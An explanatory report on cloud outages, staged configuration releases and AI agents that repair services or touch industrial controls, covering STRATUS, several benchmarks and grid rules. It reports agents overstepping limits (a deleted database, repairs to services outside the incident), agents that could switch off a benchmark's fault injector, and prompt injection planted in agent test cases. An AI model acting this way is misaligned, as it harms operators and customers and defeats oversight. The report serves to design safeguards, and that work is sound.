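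AWS engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., but other failures continued until the afternoon. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, can start new ones on a physical machine only if it keeps renewing its lease on that machine. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines.

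Then new virtual servers started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks wrongly marked equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, roughly four-fifths of it after engineers had repaired the original fault.

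Nobody had released a change that night. The defect was already in the software, and an unusual delay triggered it. A canary release would have caught the defect only if the same delay had occurred during the trial. Teams can look for such faults by deliberately slowing parts of a test system.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them on again. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer (which spreads traffic across machines) can remove when health checks fail, and to test EC2's recovery procedure at scale. The limit on removals is the most widely useful of these changes because it would contain the damage from wrong health checks, whatever their cause.

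### Cloudflare: a file with too many entries

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model looks at about 60 traits of each request, called features, and reads the list of features from a file. Cloudflare generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network to respond quickly to new attacks. The file, rather than the model's judgement, played a part in the outage of 18 November 2025.

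At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the permissions in the database from which Cloudflare built the file. The query that collected the features asked for the columns of a table without naming the database that held it. Once the query could see a second database, it returned additional copies of the columns. The file then contained more than 200 features, the maximum for which the traffic-handling software had reserved memory. (Cloudflare (2025) describes the file as having doubled, which does not fully explain how about 60 features became more than 200.)

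The newer version of the traffic software crashed and showed visitors an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots turned away genuine visitors.

Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually across the database's servers. The gradual rollout didn't protect the network, because a file from any server went everywhere. It also made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which server ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when the company's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence.

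By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file had caused the outage. At 14:24 they stopped new versions from going out. At 14:30 they sent an old version to the whole network, and most traffic recovered. This rollback was safe because the old file still worked with the current software. The remaining services were back by 17:06.

The software should have rejected a file that was too large and kept using the previous one. Instead, it called a Rust function that stops the program if the preceding step has failed. Cloudflare promised to check files it generates as strictly as customers' input, to add more switches for turning off features across the network, and to review how each part of its traffic software fails.

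### What "Fail Small" has delivered

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare made an urgent configuration change to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds and stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then put other work aside for a programme called "Fail Small", which it announced in *Code Orange* (2025).

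Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free users, then to growing shares of its other customers, and automatically reversed a release if measurements looked wrong. The programme mainly aimed to put configuration changes through the same process. Cloudflare also wanted its software to handle bad input predictably, and its engineers to have emergency access that did not depend on Cloudflare's own products.

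In February 2026, part of this work caused an outage itself, as Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their blocks of internet addresses to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove unwanted blocks by hand, and engineers wrote an automatic task to do it more safely. The task asked a server for the blocks awaiting deletion:

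```text
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The server needed a value after "pending_delete", but there was none, so it ignored the condition and returned every block. The task began deleting them all and had withdrawn about 1,100, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but not a task that removed blocks without a customer's request.

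Stopping the task did not restore the blocks. Many customers could restore theirs through Cloudflare's website, but the task had also deleted settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers had to send those settings out to every machine again. They finished more than four hours after stopping the task. Fail Small was supposed to include saved snapshots that engineers could restore quickly, but the snapshot system was not yet in use.

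On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. It had built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration in stages, monitors measurements and reverses bad changes automatically. Software that receives an unreadable file should now keep using the last good one. Engineers have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using that access in April. Cloudflare also wrote its engineering standards into a rulebook, and AI reviewers flag code that departs from it so that people can examine the code. One rule forbids production code from using the Rust function behind the November crash.

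These claims are Cloudflare's own, and the company qualifies them slightly, saying that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. It says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages but does not mention the February one, so it is unclear whether the snapshots for customers' address blocks are in use.

In mid-August the completion announcement was still the newest item in the post-mortem section of Cloudflare's blog, so the company had apparently reported no new outage there for more than three months. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because under its old practices Cloudflare had gone six years without an outage as large as the one in November 2025.

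### Why configuration and data need staged release

A program's behaviour depends on its settings and data as well as its code, so a staged release of the code tests it only with the settings and data in use at the time. Google's new check had been in every region for up to two weeks when the blank policy arrived, and Cloudflare's software had handled thousands of smaller feature files. In both cases the new policy or file changed the program's behaviour, as a code release would, but it went to everyone at once.

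Companies have good reasons to send configuration out quickly. Cloudflare needs to block new attacks, and Google's customers would notice if their quotas differed between regions. But a staged rollout can take minutes rather than hours. If Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1% of its machines five minutes before the rest, its defences would have lagged by five minutes, and the November crashes would have reached about 1% of the network. Urgent security changes might justify a shorter wait, though one such change caused the December outage.

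The software that reads the configuration can also protect against bad files by checking their size and looking for blank fields before using them, and by keeping the previous version if the new one fails. If there is no usable previous version, the company has to decide whether to let requests through unchecked. This is sensible for a quota check, since some customers would exceed their limit for an hour, but dangerous for a login check, since it could let in anyone. Cloudflare makes this choice case by case. Google has promised to make Service Control fail open, and needs to take the same care because that program also checks authorisation.

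### How much traffic a canary needs

A canary can reveal a fault only if some request triggers it. As in a parallel run, a fault that affects a share p of requests appears at least once in n requests with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing within 1,000 requests and about a 99.3% chance within 50,000.

Seeing one failure is not the same as noticing a fault, because healthy services produce errors too. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 normally fails, for reasons such as a customer's poor connection. The number of normal errors varies by chance, typically by about the square root of its average:

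| Requests to the canary | Chance that the fault appears | Normal errors | Typical variation | Extra errors from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| 900,000 | Almost 100% | 900 | 30 | 90 |

After 50,000 requests the fault has almost certainly appeared, but the difference between 50 errors and 55 is too small to cause concern. After 900,000 requests, an alarm set at 960 errors would detect the fault about 83% of the time and would go off for about 2% of healthy releases. If the service receives 1,000 requests a second and the canary gets 1% of them, collecting 900,000 takes 25 hours. Finishing sooner requires sending the canary more traffic, which exposes more users.

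Sorting errors by type can considerably shorten the wait before stopping a release, because one error message of a kind never seen before is enough to justify stopping it. Knight received 97 emails about a function it had abandoned nine years earlier. An alarm for any new kind of message would have alerted staff almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

As in a parallel run, the requests in the trial also have to resemble later ones. Google's new check affected no requests during its regional rollout because no policy used it, so more traffic would not have helped. Once the blank policy arrived, the crashes were so frequent that a canary of a few hundred requests would have shown them. To get useful results, Google needed to run the check in one region with a real policy, which the missing feature flag would have allowed.

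A canary can miss even a large rise in failures if it measures the wrong thing. In November, Cloudflare's older software returned no errors, only scores of zero. To catch the failure there, a canary would have had to track the scores or how many visitors the customers' rules were blocking.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most of these safeguards work whether a script, a person or an agent makes the change. A limit on how many address blocks can disappear in an hour would have stopped Cloudflare's clean-up task, and would stop an agent that made the same mistake. These cases also qualify the argument that release controls make core systems safer for agents. At Google and Cloudflare, those controls covered code, while configuration and policy changes reached production by a faster route. An agent with access to that route could have broken the entire network, however carefully the company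 tested its code. Before letting agents change a core system, a team therefore has to find every route by which changes can reach production, and give agents access only to those that release changes in stages.

Unlike an agent, ordinary automation repeats a fixed procedure. Cloudflare's engineers could find the one request that returned every address block, correct it, and be confident that the task would not send the faulty version again. AWS's fault depended on timing and was harder to foresee, but the Enactors could take only a few kinds of action, and engineers could list these and test them in different orders.

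An agent may choose a new procedure each time. After removing unwanted address blocks correctly a hundred times through the server, it might meet an error and edit the database directly, and the earlier successes would be little evidence that this edit was safe. The PocketOS agent deleted a database during a task that did not require deleting anything, so testing how well it deleted things would have missed the danger. Teams can test a script's steps, but for an agent they also need limits on results, such as how much it can delete and how quickly, that apply whatever steps it chooses.

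Improvising can limit an outage or make it worse. Cloudflare's task kept deleting because nobody had written an instruction for handling a wrong list. An agent might have noticed that the list contained every customer's blocks and stopped to ask, though a team could not count on this. Knight's staff had no procedure for such an emergency, so they improvised. They removed the new code, which was a reasonable guess but spread the fault from one server to eight.

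## Agents that repair running services

Amazon, Microsoft and others now sell agents for emergencies like the one at Knight Capital. Such an agent can start work within seconds of an alarm, at any hour. This shortens the outage if the repair is right, but a wrong repair can turn a fault in one service into a failure of several.

### From alarm to repair

To repair a running service, an agent detects that something is wrong, locates the failing part, diagnoses the cause, makes a change, and verifies that the service has recovered. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name designed to do all five steps without human help.

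In one trial, a hotel-booking application had been reinstalled without storage for its databases. STRATUS found failing requests in the search and recommendation functions, read the logs, and attributed the failures to the connection to a directory that services use to find one another. It wrote a list of things to check and submitted the job as finished without changing anything. A test then sent the application 117 requests, all of which failed. STRATUS went back to the logs, saw that one service couldn't reach its database, and found that the database was still waiting for storage. It solved the problem after about 14 minutes.

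The agent's first diagnosis was wrong but did no harm, because the agent had only read logs and settings. A company can give an agent a read-only credential to find faults and propose repairs long before it lets the agent make those repairs, just as it can let an agent plan Terraform changes before letting it apply them.

Engineers can sometimes act before they diagnose a fault. Chen and colleagues point out that a team can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which component failed, and look for the cause later.

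### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can run only read-only commands. The mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. A fixed-rule program decides which agent runs next, so a language model cannot skip the undo. A separate fixed-rule check blocks dangerous commands and commands that wait for keyboard input. Without this check, about a tenth of the commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o would have made the agent hang.

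The system works on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines. Engineers describe what should be running, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting what is running until it matches the description. The undo agent can therefore reverse a change by restoring the old description.

Chen and colleagues' main rule is that a repair must not leave the system worse than before. They measure how bad things are with a weighted sum:

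severity = w₁ × alarms + w₂ × missed service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before each repair attempt, the mitigation agent records the state of the system. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures severity again, counting a system that is completely down as infinitely severe. If severity has risen, the undo agent reverses the changes. Otherwise, the mitigation agent keeps them. As long as undo works, the system ends no worse than the agent found it, however many attempts the agent makes.

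Suppose that a shop's order service fails to restart after an update because a setting contains the wrong database port. The agent wrongly guesses that the service is short of memory. It raises the limit from 1 GB to 2 GB and then to 4 GB, which takes memory away from the login service. With every weight set to 1 and no unhealthy machines, severity might change like this:

| | Alarms | Missed targets | Severity | Next step |
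|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4 | 2 | 6 | Raise the memory limit |
| After raising the limit | 7 | 3 | 10 | Undo |
| After the undo | 4 | 2 | 6 | Try another repair |
| After correcting the port | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep the change |

STRATUS saves the state before every change and reverses the latest change first. If it had raised a service from 1 GB to 2 GB and then to 4 GB, it would return the service to 2 GB and then to 1 GB. Reversing the changes in the opposite order would leave the service at 2 GB instead of the original 1 GB.

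Undo restores the earlier state only if every command can be reversed, the saved state includes everything the command changed, and nobody else changes the same settings in the meantime. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, if an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. It also lets only one of its agents make changes at a time. But this limit doesn't apply to engineers, who may be trying their own repairs during an outage. If an engineer corrects a setting while the agent is working, the undo could erase the correction.

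The rule has other gaps. It compares severity only before and after an attempt, so severity can rise in between. In one of the paper's examples, it rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and customers are exposed to the higher severity in the meantime. The rule also covers only the harm included in the severity formula. If an agent deleted a blocked queue of orders, it might clear every alarm and lower the severity, even though the shop had lost the orders.

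### What undo cannot restore

The Stack has called for tools that undo an agent's specific actions, because restoring a whole backup can cause a long outage. But rollback "cannot reverse irreversible external actions" (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*). For these, a company needs a compensating action, which makes up for the original as far as possible.

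| What happened before the undo | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The service emailed customers that their orders were cancelled | Send a correction | Some customers have already bought elsewhere |
| It charged cards twice | Refund the second charge | Some customers have paid overdraft fees |
| It made private files public | Close access, change exposed passwords and tell the people affected | Anyone who copied the files still has them |

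Writes made after a repair cause a subtler problem. Suppose an agent switches the order service to a standby database at 10:00, and an engineer reverses the switch at 10:20. The original setting is restored, but 300 new orders are in the standby database and missing from the main one, so someone has to copy them across. If the main database still lists as available an item that a customer bought at 10:10, the shop may sell it twice. More of these writes build up the longer a bad repair stays in place, which is a good reason to verify repairs quickly.

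A team can also prevent some of these effects by holding outgoing emails and payments in a queue while an agent works and releasing them only after the checks pass. This delays legitimate messages too, so it suits a repair that takes minutes better than one that takes hours.

### Results on simulated clouds

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which researchers cause a fault in a small cloud application and an agent has to repair it. Some of the STRATUS researchers had helped build these benchmarks. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69.2% of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems and 50% of ITBench's 18. The best competing agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%.

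The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| STRATUS with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt. Undo made no difference on ITBench because of a flaw in the benchmark. In eight problems, restarting the failed programs removed the fault because the software causing it did not recognise the restarted copies. A real configuration error would remain after a restart.

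Those results are now historical, as GPT-4o dates from 2024. Several of the same researchers have since built a harder benchmark with 90 problems. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, used it to test STRATUS with newer models, along with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the agent, the model and the amount of background noise, 40.4 to 78.5% of the repairs worked. The researchers also counted how often an agent both diagnosed a problem correctly and repaired it:

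| Without background noise | Problems taken from the older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

These figures are rough because only 13 problems were of the new kinds. Claude Code even did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without it. But the drop is large for all three agents, and some of the failures were consistent. For example, when a disk began returning errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk.

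Agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired 22 to 62% of the failures. Some noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, while others applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. Such a lucky fix is risky in a live service because the symptoms may go away while the cause remains.

### Why a simulation can mislead

The older benchmarks make agents look better than they are. They mostly cause one fault in an otherwise quiet system and tell the agent that there is a problem to solve. An engineer on call gets a stream of alarms, some irrelevant, and has to work out whether they have one cause or several. Clark and colleagues also note that agents could find the program the benchmark uses to cause the fault and switch it off.

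In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) caused about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and ran the agent every two minutes. A method earned credit for each fault it linked to the right alarms, located and repaired. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, from a method that grouped alarms by fixed rules and used a language model only for the diagnosis and the repair plan. A set of fixed procedures with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

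Some agents also made the service worse. With the model Kimi K2.5, one method left users with about 50% more failed and slow requests than if nobody had intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method left them slightly better off, so the harm may depend heavily on the model or on chance.

SRE-Marathon is probably harsher than most real shifts. Tian and colleagues deliberately caused more faults than a typical hour would bring, removed each one after 4 to 12 minutes, and gave the agent less than two minutes per turn. In one run, Claude Code found the failing service and eventually chose the right repair, but too late for it to take effect before the fault ended. A company would still have benefited from that repair. Running the models cost less than $8 for a whole session. Simulations can also underrate agents because a company's own agent could read notes from earlier incidents, and some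 benchmarks mark a correct diagnosis as wrong if its wording doesn't match a fixed label.

Stronger models would probably do better, but the 2026 results don't suggest that the problem is solved. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer set of 20 tasks, cites ITBench-AA, another 2026 benchmark, on which frontier models score below 50%, according to its title.

Evidence from live services is more favourable. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, describes an agent called KRCA that cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another agent, XiHe, helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. A third, DualLane, had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year in use. That rate would be acceptable for proposals that an engineer checks, but high for unsupervised changes. According to the review, all these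 reports come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated the results. The largest gains are also in diagnosis rather than repair.

### Finishing the task and acting safely

A benchmark that checks only whether the service recovered can miss harm the agent caused during the repair. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured completion and safety separately for agents doing office tasks with files, websites and other tools. They planted malicious content in each of 328 cases, for example in an uploaded file or a web page, and defined beforehand which actions were unsafe. These included leaking data and destroying files, and failed attempts also counted.

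They ran every case on 20 combinations of agent software and model, for a total of 6,560 runs. The agents finished 93.7% of the tasks, and 66.22% of all runs were both complete and unsafe. Unsafe runs finished the task 97.4% of the time, compared with about 86% for the other runs. This may be partly because a run that breaks down early has less opportunity to finish the task or do something unsafe.

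The 66.22% comes from tests in which every case contained an attack, the researchers added no defences, and the agents weren't repairing services, so it is not an estimate of how often agents cause incidents at work. It does show that finishing a task is poor evidence that an agent acted safely. Repair agents may face similar attacks, because logs often contain text that outsiders typed, such as search queries, and an attacker could write an instruction there.

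An agent can also overreach without being attacked. In SRE-Marathon, one agent using GPT-5.6 Luna directed 35% of its repairs at services outside the incident it was handling, while Claude Code made no such repairs. A company should therefore check both whether the alarms stopped and what else the agent changed.

### When to let an agent act alone

Whether speed justifies the risk depends on how often the agent is right and how much a wrong repair costs. Suppose that an engineer would end an outage in 60 minutes and an agent could end it in 10. A correct repair saves 50 minutes. If a wrong one adds 200 minutes, the agent breaks even when its success rate s satisfies

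s × 50 = (1 − s) × 200, which gives s = 80%

If undo limits the damage of a wrong repair to 10 extra minutes, the break-even rate falls to about 17%. The best repair rate in SREGym was 78.5%, just below the original break-even rate but far above the new one. With these invented times, a dependable undo matters more than a better model. But the calculation leaves out losses that can't be undone, such as a deleted database, which could outweigh hundreds of quick repairs.

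Companies can therefore approve some kinds of repair in advance and send the others to a person. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested an automatic way of doing this. Their system, GuardedAct, first tries each repair on a simplified copy of the service to estimate its blast radius, B. It then calculates a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

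Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered, and r measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily a team can reverse that type of repair. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and sends the rest to an engineer.

The researchers set r at 0.90 for undoing a configuration change and 0.10 for a restart. A restart erases whatever the program held in memory, and other services may depend on it. In one of their tests, a language model without safeguards restarted a service that was running out of memory, and the disruption spread to three others. Under the formula, a restart goes ahead automatically only if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest.

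In 500 trials of five faults, GuardedAct reduced the share of healthy services that a repair damaged from 25.6% to 5.2%. It added about eight seconds per repair and sent 35% of repairs to a person. The test was small and used a model of roughly GPT-4's ability. The formula also has a serious weakness, because undoing a configuration change always scores at least 0.9. GuardedAct would therefore approve it however large the blast radius, even though going back to the old version was the harmful step at Knight Capital.

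A company could start with rules like these:

| Repair | Approve automatically? |
|---|---|
| Read logs and draft a repair | Yes, with a read-only credential |
| Restart one copy of a service | Yes, if other copies can carry the traffic and the agent cannot keep repeating it |
| Undo a recent configuration change | Yes, on one machine first, if the old version can handle current data |
| Add servers | Yes, up to a spending limit |
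| Move traffic to another region | Only after a script confirms that the region has room |
| Delete data or environments, change permissions, alter a database's structure, or charge or contact customers | No |

The last row would cover Kiro's reported deletion of the Cost Explorer environment.

Before approving any type of repair, the company can have the agent propose it during real incidents while engineers decide what to do. If the engineers find nothing wrong with 300 proposals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, by the same calculation as for a parallel run. That bound applies only to incidents like the ones in the trial, so the agent should still hand unfamiliar failures to a person.

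## Power, water and industrial control systems

STRATUS could undo a bad repair because the earlier state of a cloud service is a description that software can restore. Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Undoing a change to an OT system restores its settings but doesn't repair physical damage the change caused, such as a burst pipe.

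Many of these computers are programmable logic controllers, which read sensors, run a short program and adjust motors and valves many times a second. A utility may keep one for decades, because replacing it means stopping whatever it controls. Even small changes may have to wait for a maintenance window, and engineers rarely have a full copy of the plant to test them on. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in seven countries, warns that AI systems may be too slow for control work with strict timing and that older equipment often lacks standardized data formats.

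### A valve that closes too fast

Suppose that a waterworks pumps water through a 3 km pipe to a tower. When the tower is full, the controller stops the pump and takes 30 seconds to close a valve at the tower. The water in the pipe has momentum, so closing the valve sends a pressure wave back towards the pump. If the valve closes before the wave can return, the rise in pressure is

density × wave speed × change in water speed = 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1.5 m/s = 1.5 million pascals

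or 15 bar, about 15 times the pressure of the atmosphere. The wave needs six seconds to travel to the pump and back. Closing the valve more slowly than that reduces the rise roughly in proportion. In this invented example, the pipe normally holds 6 bar and can withstand 16:

| Closing time | Rise in pressure | Peak pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 bar | 9 bar |
| 10 seconds | 9 bar | 15 bar |
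| 3 seconds | 15 bar | 21 bar |

An agent asked to stop the tower from overflowing might notice that the valve closes slowly and cut its closing time from 30 seconds to 3. The new program would pass every test on a spare controller in a workshop, because the valve would close on time and the workshop has no 3 km pipe. At the real station, the pipe could burst the first time the valve closed.

The staged releases that protect cloud services don't help much here. A company with 40 similar stations could change one first, but it can't apply the new setting to only 1% of a pipe. A cautious trial at 10 seconds would also look successful, because the pressure would stay 1 bar below the limit.

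### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether an established technology would do the job before using AI. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets such as 25% less downtime. They expect predictive models to run near the machines and language models to run mostly on business networks, using data exported from the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

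Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic systems that include real controller hardware. The AI system should enter production only after that, for further tests. The guidance allows simulated controllers to speed up testing when there is no need to model physical effects, but tests involving the valve do need to model them.

Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety. An AI system's recommendations should go through the plant's existing change process. If the system updates control logic itself, the operator should require a person to step in when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. Even then, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room knows. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, which would prevent the confusion that silent agents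 cause in software projects.

To keep networks separate, the plant should push data out to the AI system and give it no permanent connection back in, because attackers could use that connection to enter the plant's network. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, and some had no password.

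Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and the operator should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before that happens.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves the hardest decisions to operators, including how much testing is enough, where to set the thresholds and which actions always need a person's approval. Some of this is unavoidable, because a safe state for a dam differs from one for a chemical plant, but it is a lot for small utilities to take on. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, the security executive John Watters describes a water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who covers everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed firmer guidelines, which it calls "bright-line criteria",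 to inform regulators.

### Three jobs for an agent at the pumping station

The waterworks could give an agent copies of its sensor data to analyse, have it draft controller changes for an engineer, or let it write to the live controller.

| The agent's job | Possible failure | Independent safety mechanism | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse copied data | It misses a worn bearing, and the motor overheats | A temperature switch that cuts the motor's power | Start the standby pump and return to inspections by calendar |
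| Draft a change | An engineer approves the 3-second closing time | A spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 12 bar | Reload the saved program and repair any damage |
| Write to the live controller | A stuck sensor reports a low level, and the agent keeps pumping into a full tower | A float switch in the tower, wired to the motor | Switch the pump to manual at the station |

An agent that only analyses copied data can still cause harm if staff stop making their own checks. CISA suggests training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

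The safety of a drafted change depends on whether the engineer knows why the valve closes slowly. The edit only replaces one number with another, so it looks as harmless as a renamed database in Terraform. If the person who chose 30 seconds retired without writing down the reason, the controller is a legacy system, however important it is. The company could require a pressure calculation for every change to a valve's timing. A fixed rule could also reject any closing time under 20 seconds.

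An agent that writes to the live controller needs the same limit inside the controller, where the agent cannot change it. The controller should also restrict how often settings can change, and keep the last approved settings if the agent loses its connection or sends invalid commands. These limits would not stop the overflow, because the stuck sensor shows a nearly empty tower and every command to keep pumping is therefore within the limits. An overflow alarm that used the same sensor would not go off either, but the float switch works because it doesn't use that sensor.

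Business software rarely has anything as dependable as a spring or a float, but engineers choose these devices based on how often they expect the plant to need them. Suppose a relief valve fails to open once in every 100 times it is needed. If a dangerous surge happens once every ten years, the pipe will burst about once in a thousand years, but if an agent causes a surge every month, it will burst about once every eight years. The company should therefore investigate every time the relief valve opens, even if nothing broke.

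### AI that already changes live settings

AI controls some industrial equipment. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2018 that an AI system was adjusting the cooling in several of Google's data centres. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against its own safety limits before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that its AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand. According to CISA, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

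These examples show that AI can operate live equipment within fixed limits, but they are weak evidence about agents. Each system learned one process and could adjust only a few values, whereas a language-model agent with access to a controller might rewrite the controller's program. The reports of success for the Google and Yokogawa systems also came from the companies that built them.

Elsewhere, AI only advises human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of Texas's grid, describes machine learning that gives control-room staff forecasts and recommendations but leaves the decisions to them.

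Public reports about language models and operational technology (OT) have mostly been about attackers. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes intruders who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claude identified a gateway to the control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for one, but the intruders did not get through. Even if no accidents with utilities' own agents had been reported, that would be little evidence that the agents are safe, because utilities may have given few of them access to live controllers, and an agent's mistake may go unreported if a safety device such as a relief valve prevents an accident.

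### Change control on the North American grid

Unlike the guidance, the grid's rules are binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The current standard for changes to control systems, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to keep a baseline for each covered system, which records its software, security patches and open network ports. Someone has to authorize any change that departs from the baseline, and for the systems that matter most to the grid, the utility has to test the change first.

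FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order issued in March, approved a successor that takes effect in 2028. Utilities increasingly want to run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and a fixed baseline works poorly for virtual computers because software can create and remove them at any moment. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May. Utilities can adopt the new standards early, starting six months after that date.

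Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a utility has to authorize changes that alter how its cybersecurity controls behave. For high-impact systems it also has to:

- test each such change before making it, either on a close copy or on the live system in a way that limits harm,
- record how the test copy differed from the real system, and
- look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

After a change, the utility has to verify that the security controls still work. Emergencies are exempt from the test beforehand.

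The requirements do not mention AI agents. However, NERC's accepted evidence of authorization includes a record that authorizes a system to automate changes. The drafters probably had ordinary automation in mind, but a utility might argue that one such record also covers every change an agent later decides to make. Under that reading, the tests would still apply to each change, but no person would have to approve it.

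The standard is also about security, so it would not prevent the mistake at the pumping station. If an agent at a power station set a cooling-water valve to close in 3 seconds, every password and firewall would work as before. The change would need no authorization under CIP-010-5, and it would pass a test that checked only the security controls. The station would have to rely on its own engineering rules to catch the error.

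In 2008 FERC allowed exceptions so that utilities would not have to scrap long-lived devices that could not meet the security rules. The new standards let a utility decide for itself that a device cannot perform a required action and choose an alternative protection. FERC worried that nobody would oversee these decisions, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and make utilities report their decisions.

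CIP-010 doesn't cover systems that NERC classes as low-impact. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's warning that a growing share of OT lies outside the stricter standards. In March, FERC (2026) approved extra protection for low-impact systems, including checks on remote users, but did not put them under CIP-010. The standards don't apply to waterworks either. A water company could follow the OT recommendations of NIST, the US standards institute. These are listed in CSF Tools' *CM-3* and include testing, validating and documenting a change before finalizing it.

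Rules about AI on the grid do not appear imminent. According to a post on Energy Central, a power industry website, almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it. In *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a July presentation of NERC's plans, attacks on AI tools rank 18th among 21 risks in an industry survey. That survey item does not cover mistakes made by the tools, and none of the proposed changes to the standards concerns AI.

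### Running the pumps by hand

When both the agent and the controller are out of action, staff have to operate the equipment themselves. CISA's CI Fortify programme, begun in May 2026, tells operators to prepare for a conflict in which they must disconnect their control systems from outside networks. An agent hosted in the cloud would be one of the first services they lost. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government*, operators should plan to run safely for "weeks to months while isolated" and practise replacing systems or working manually.

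Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

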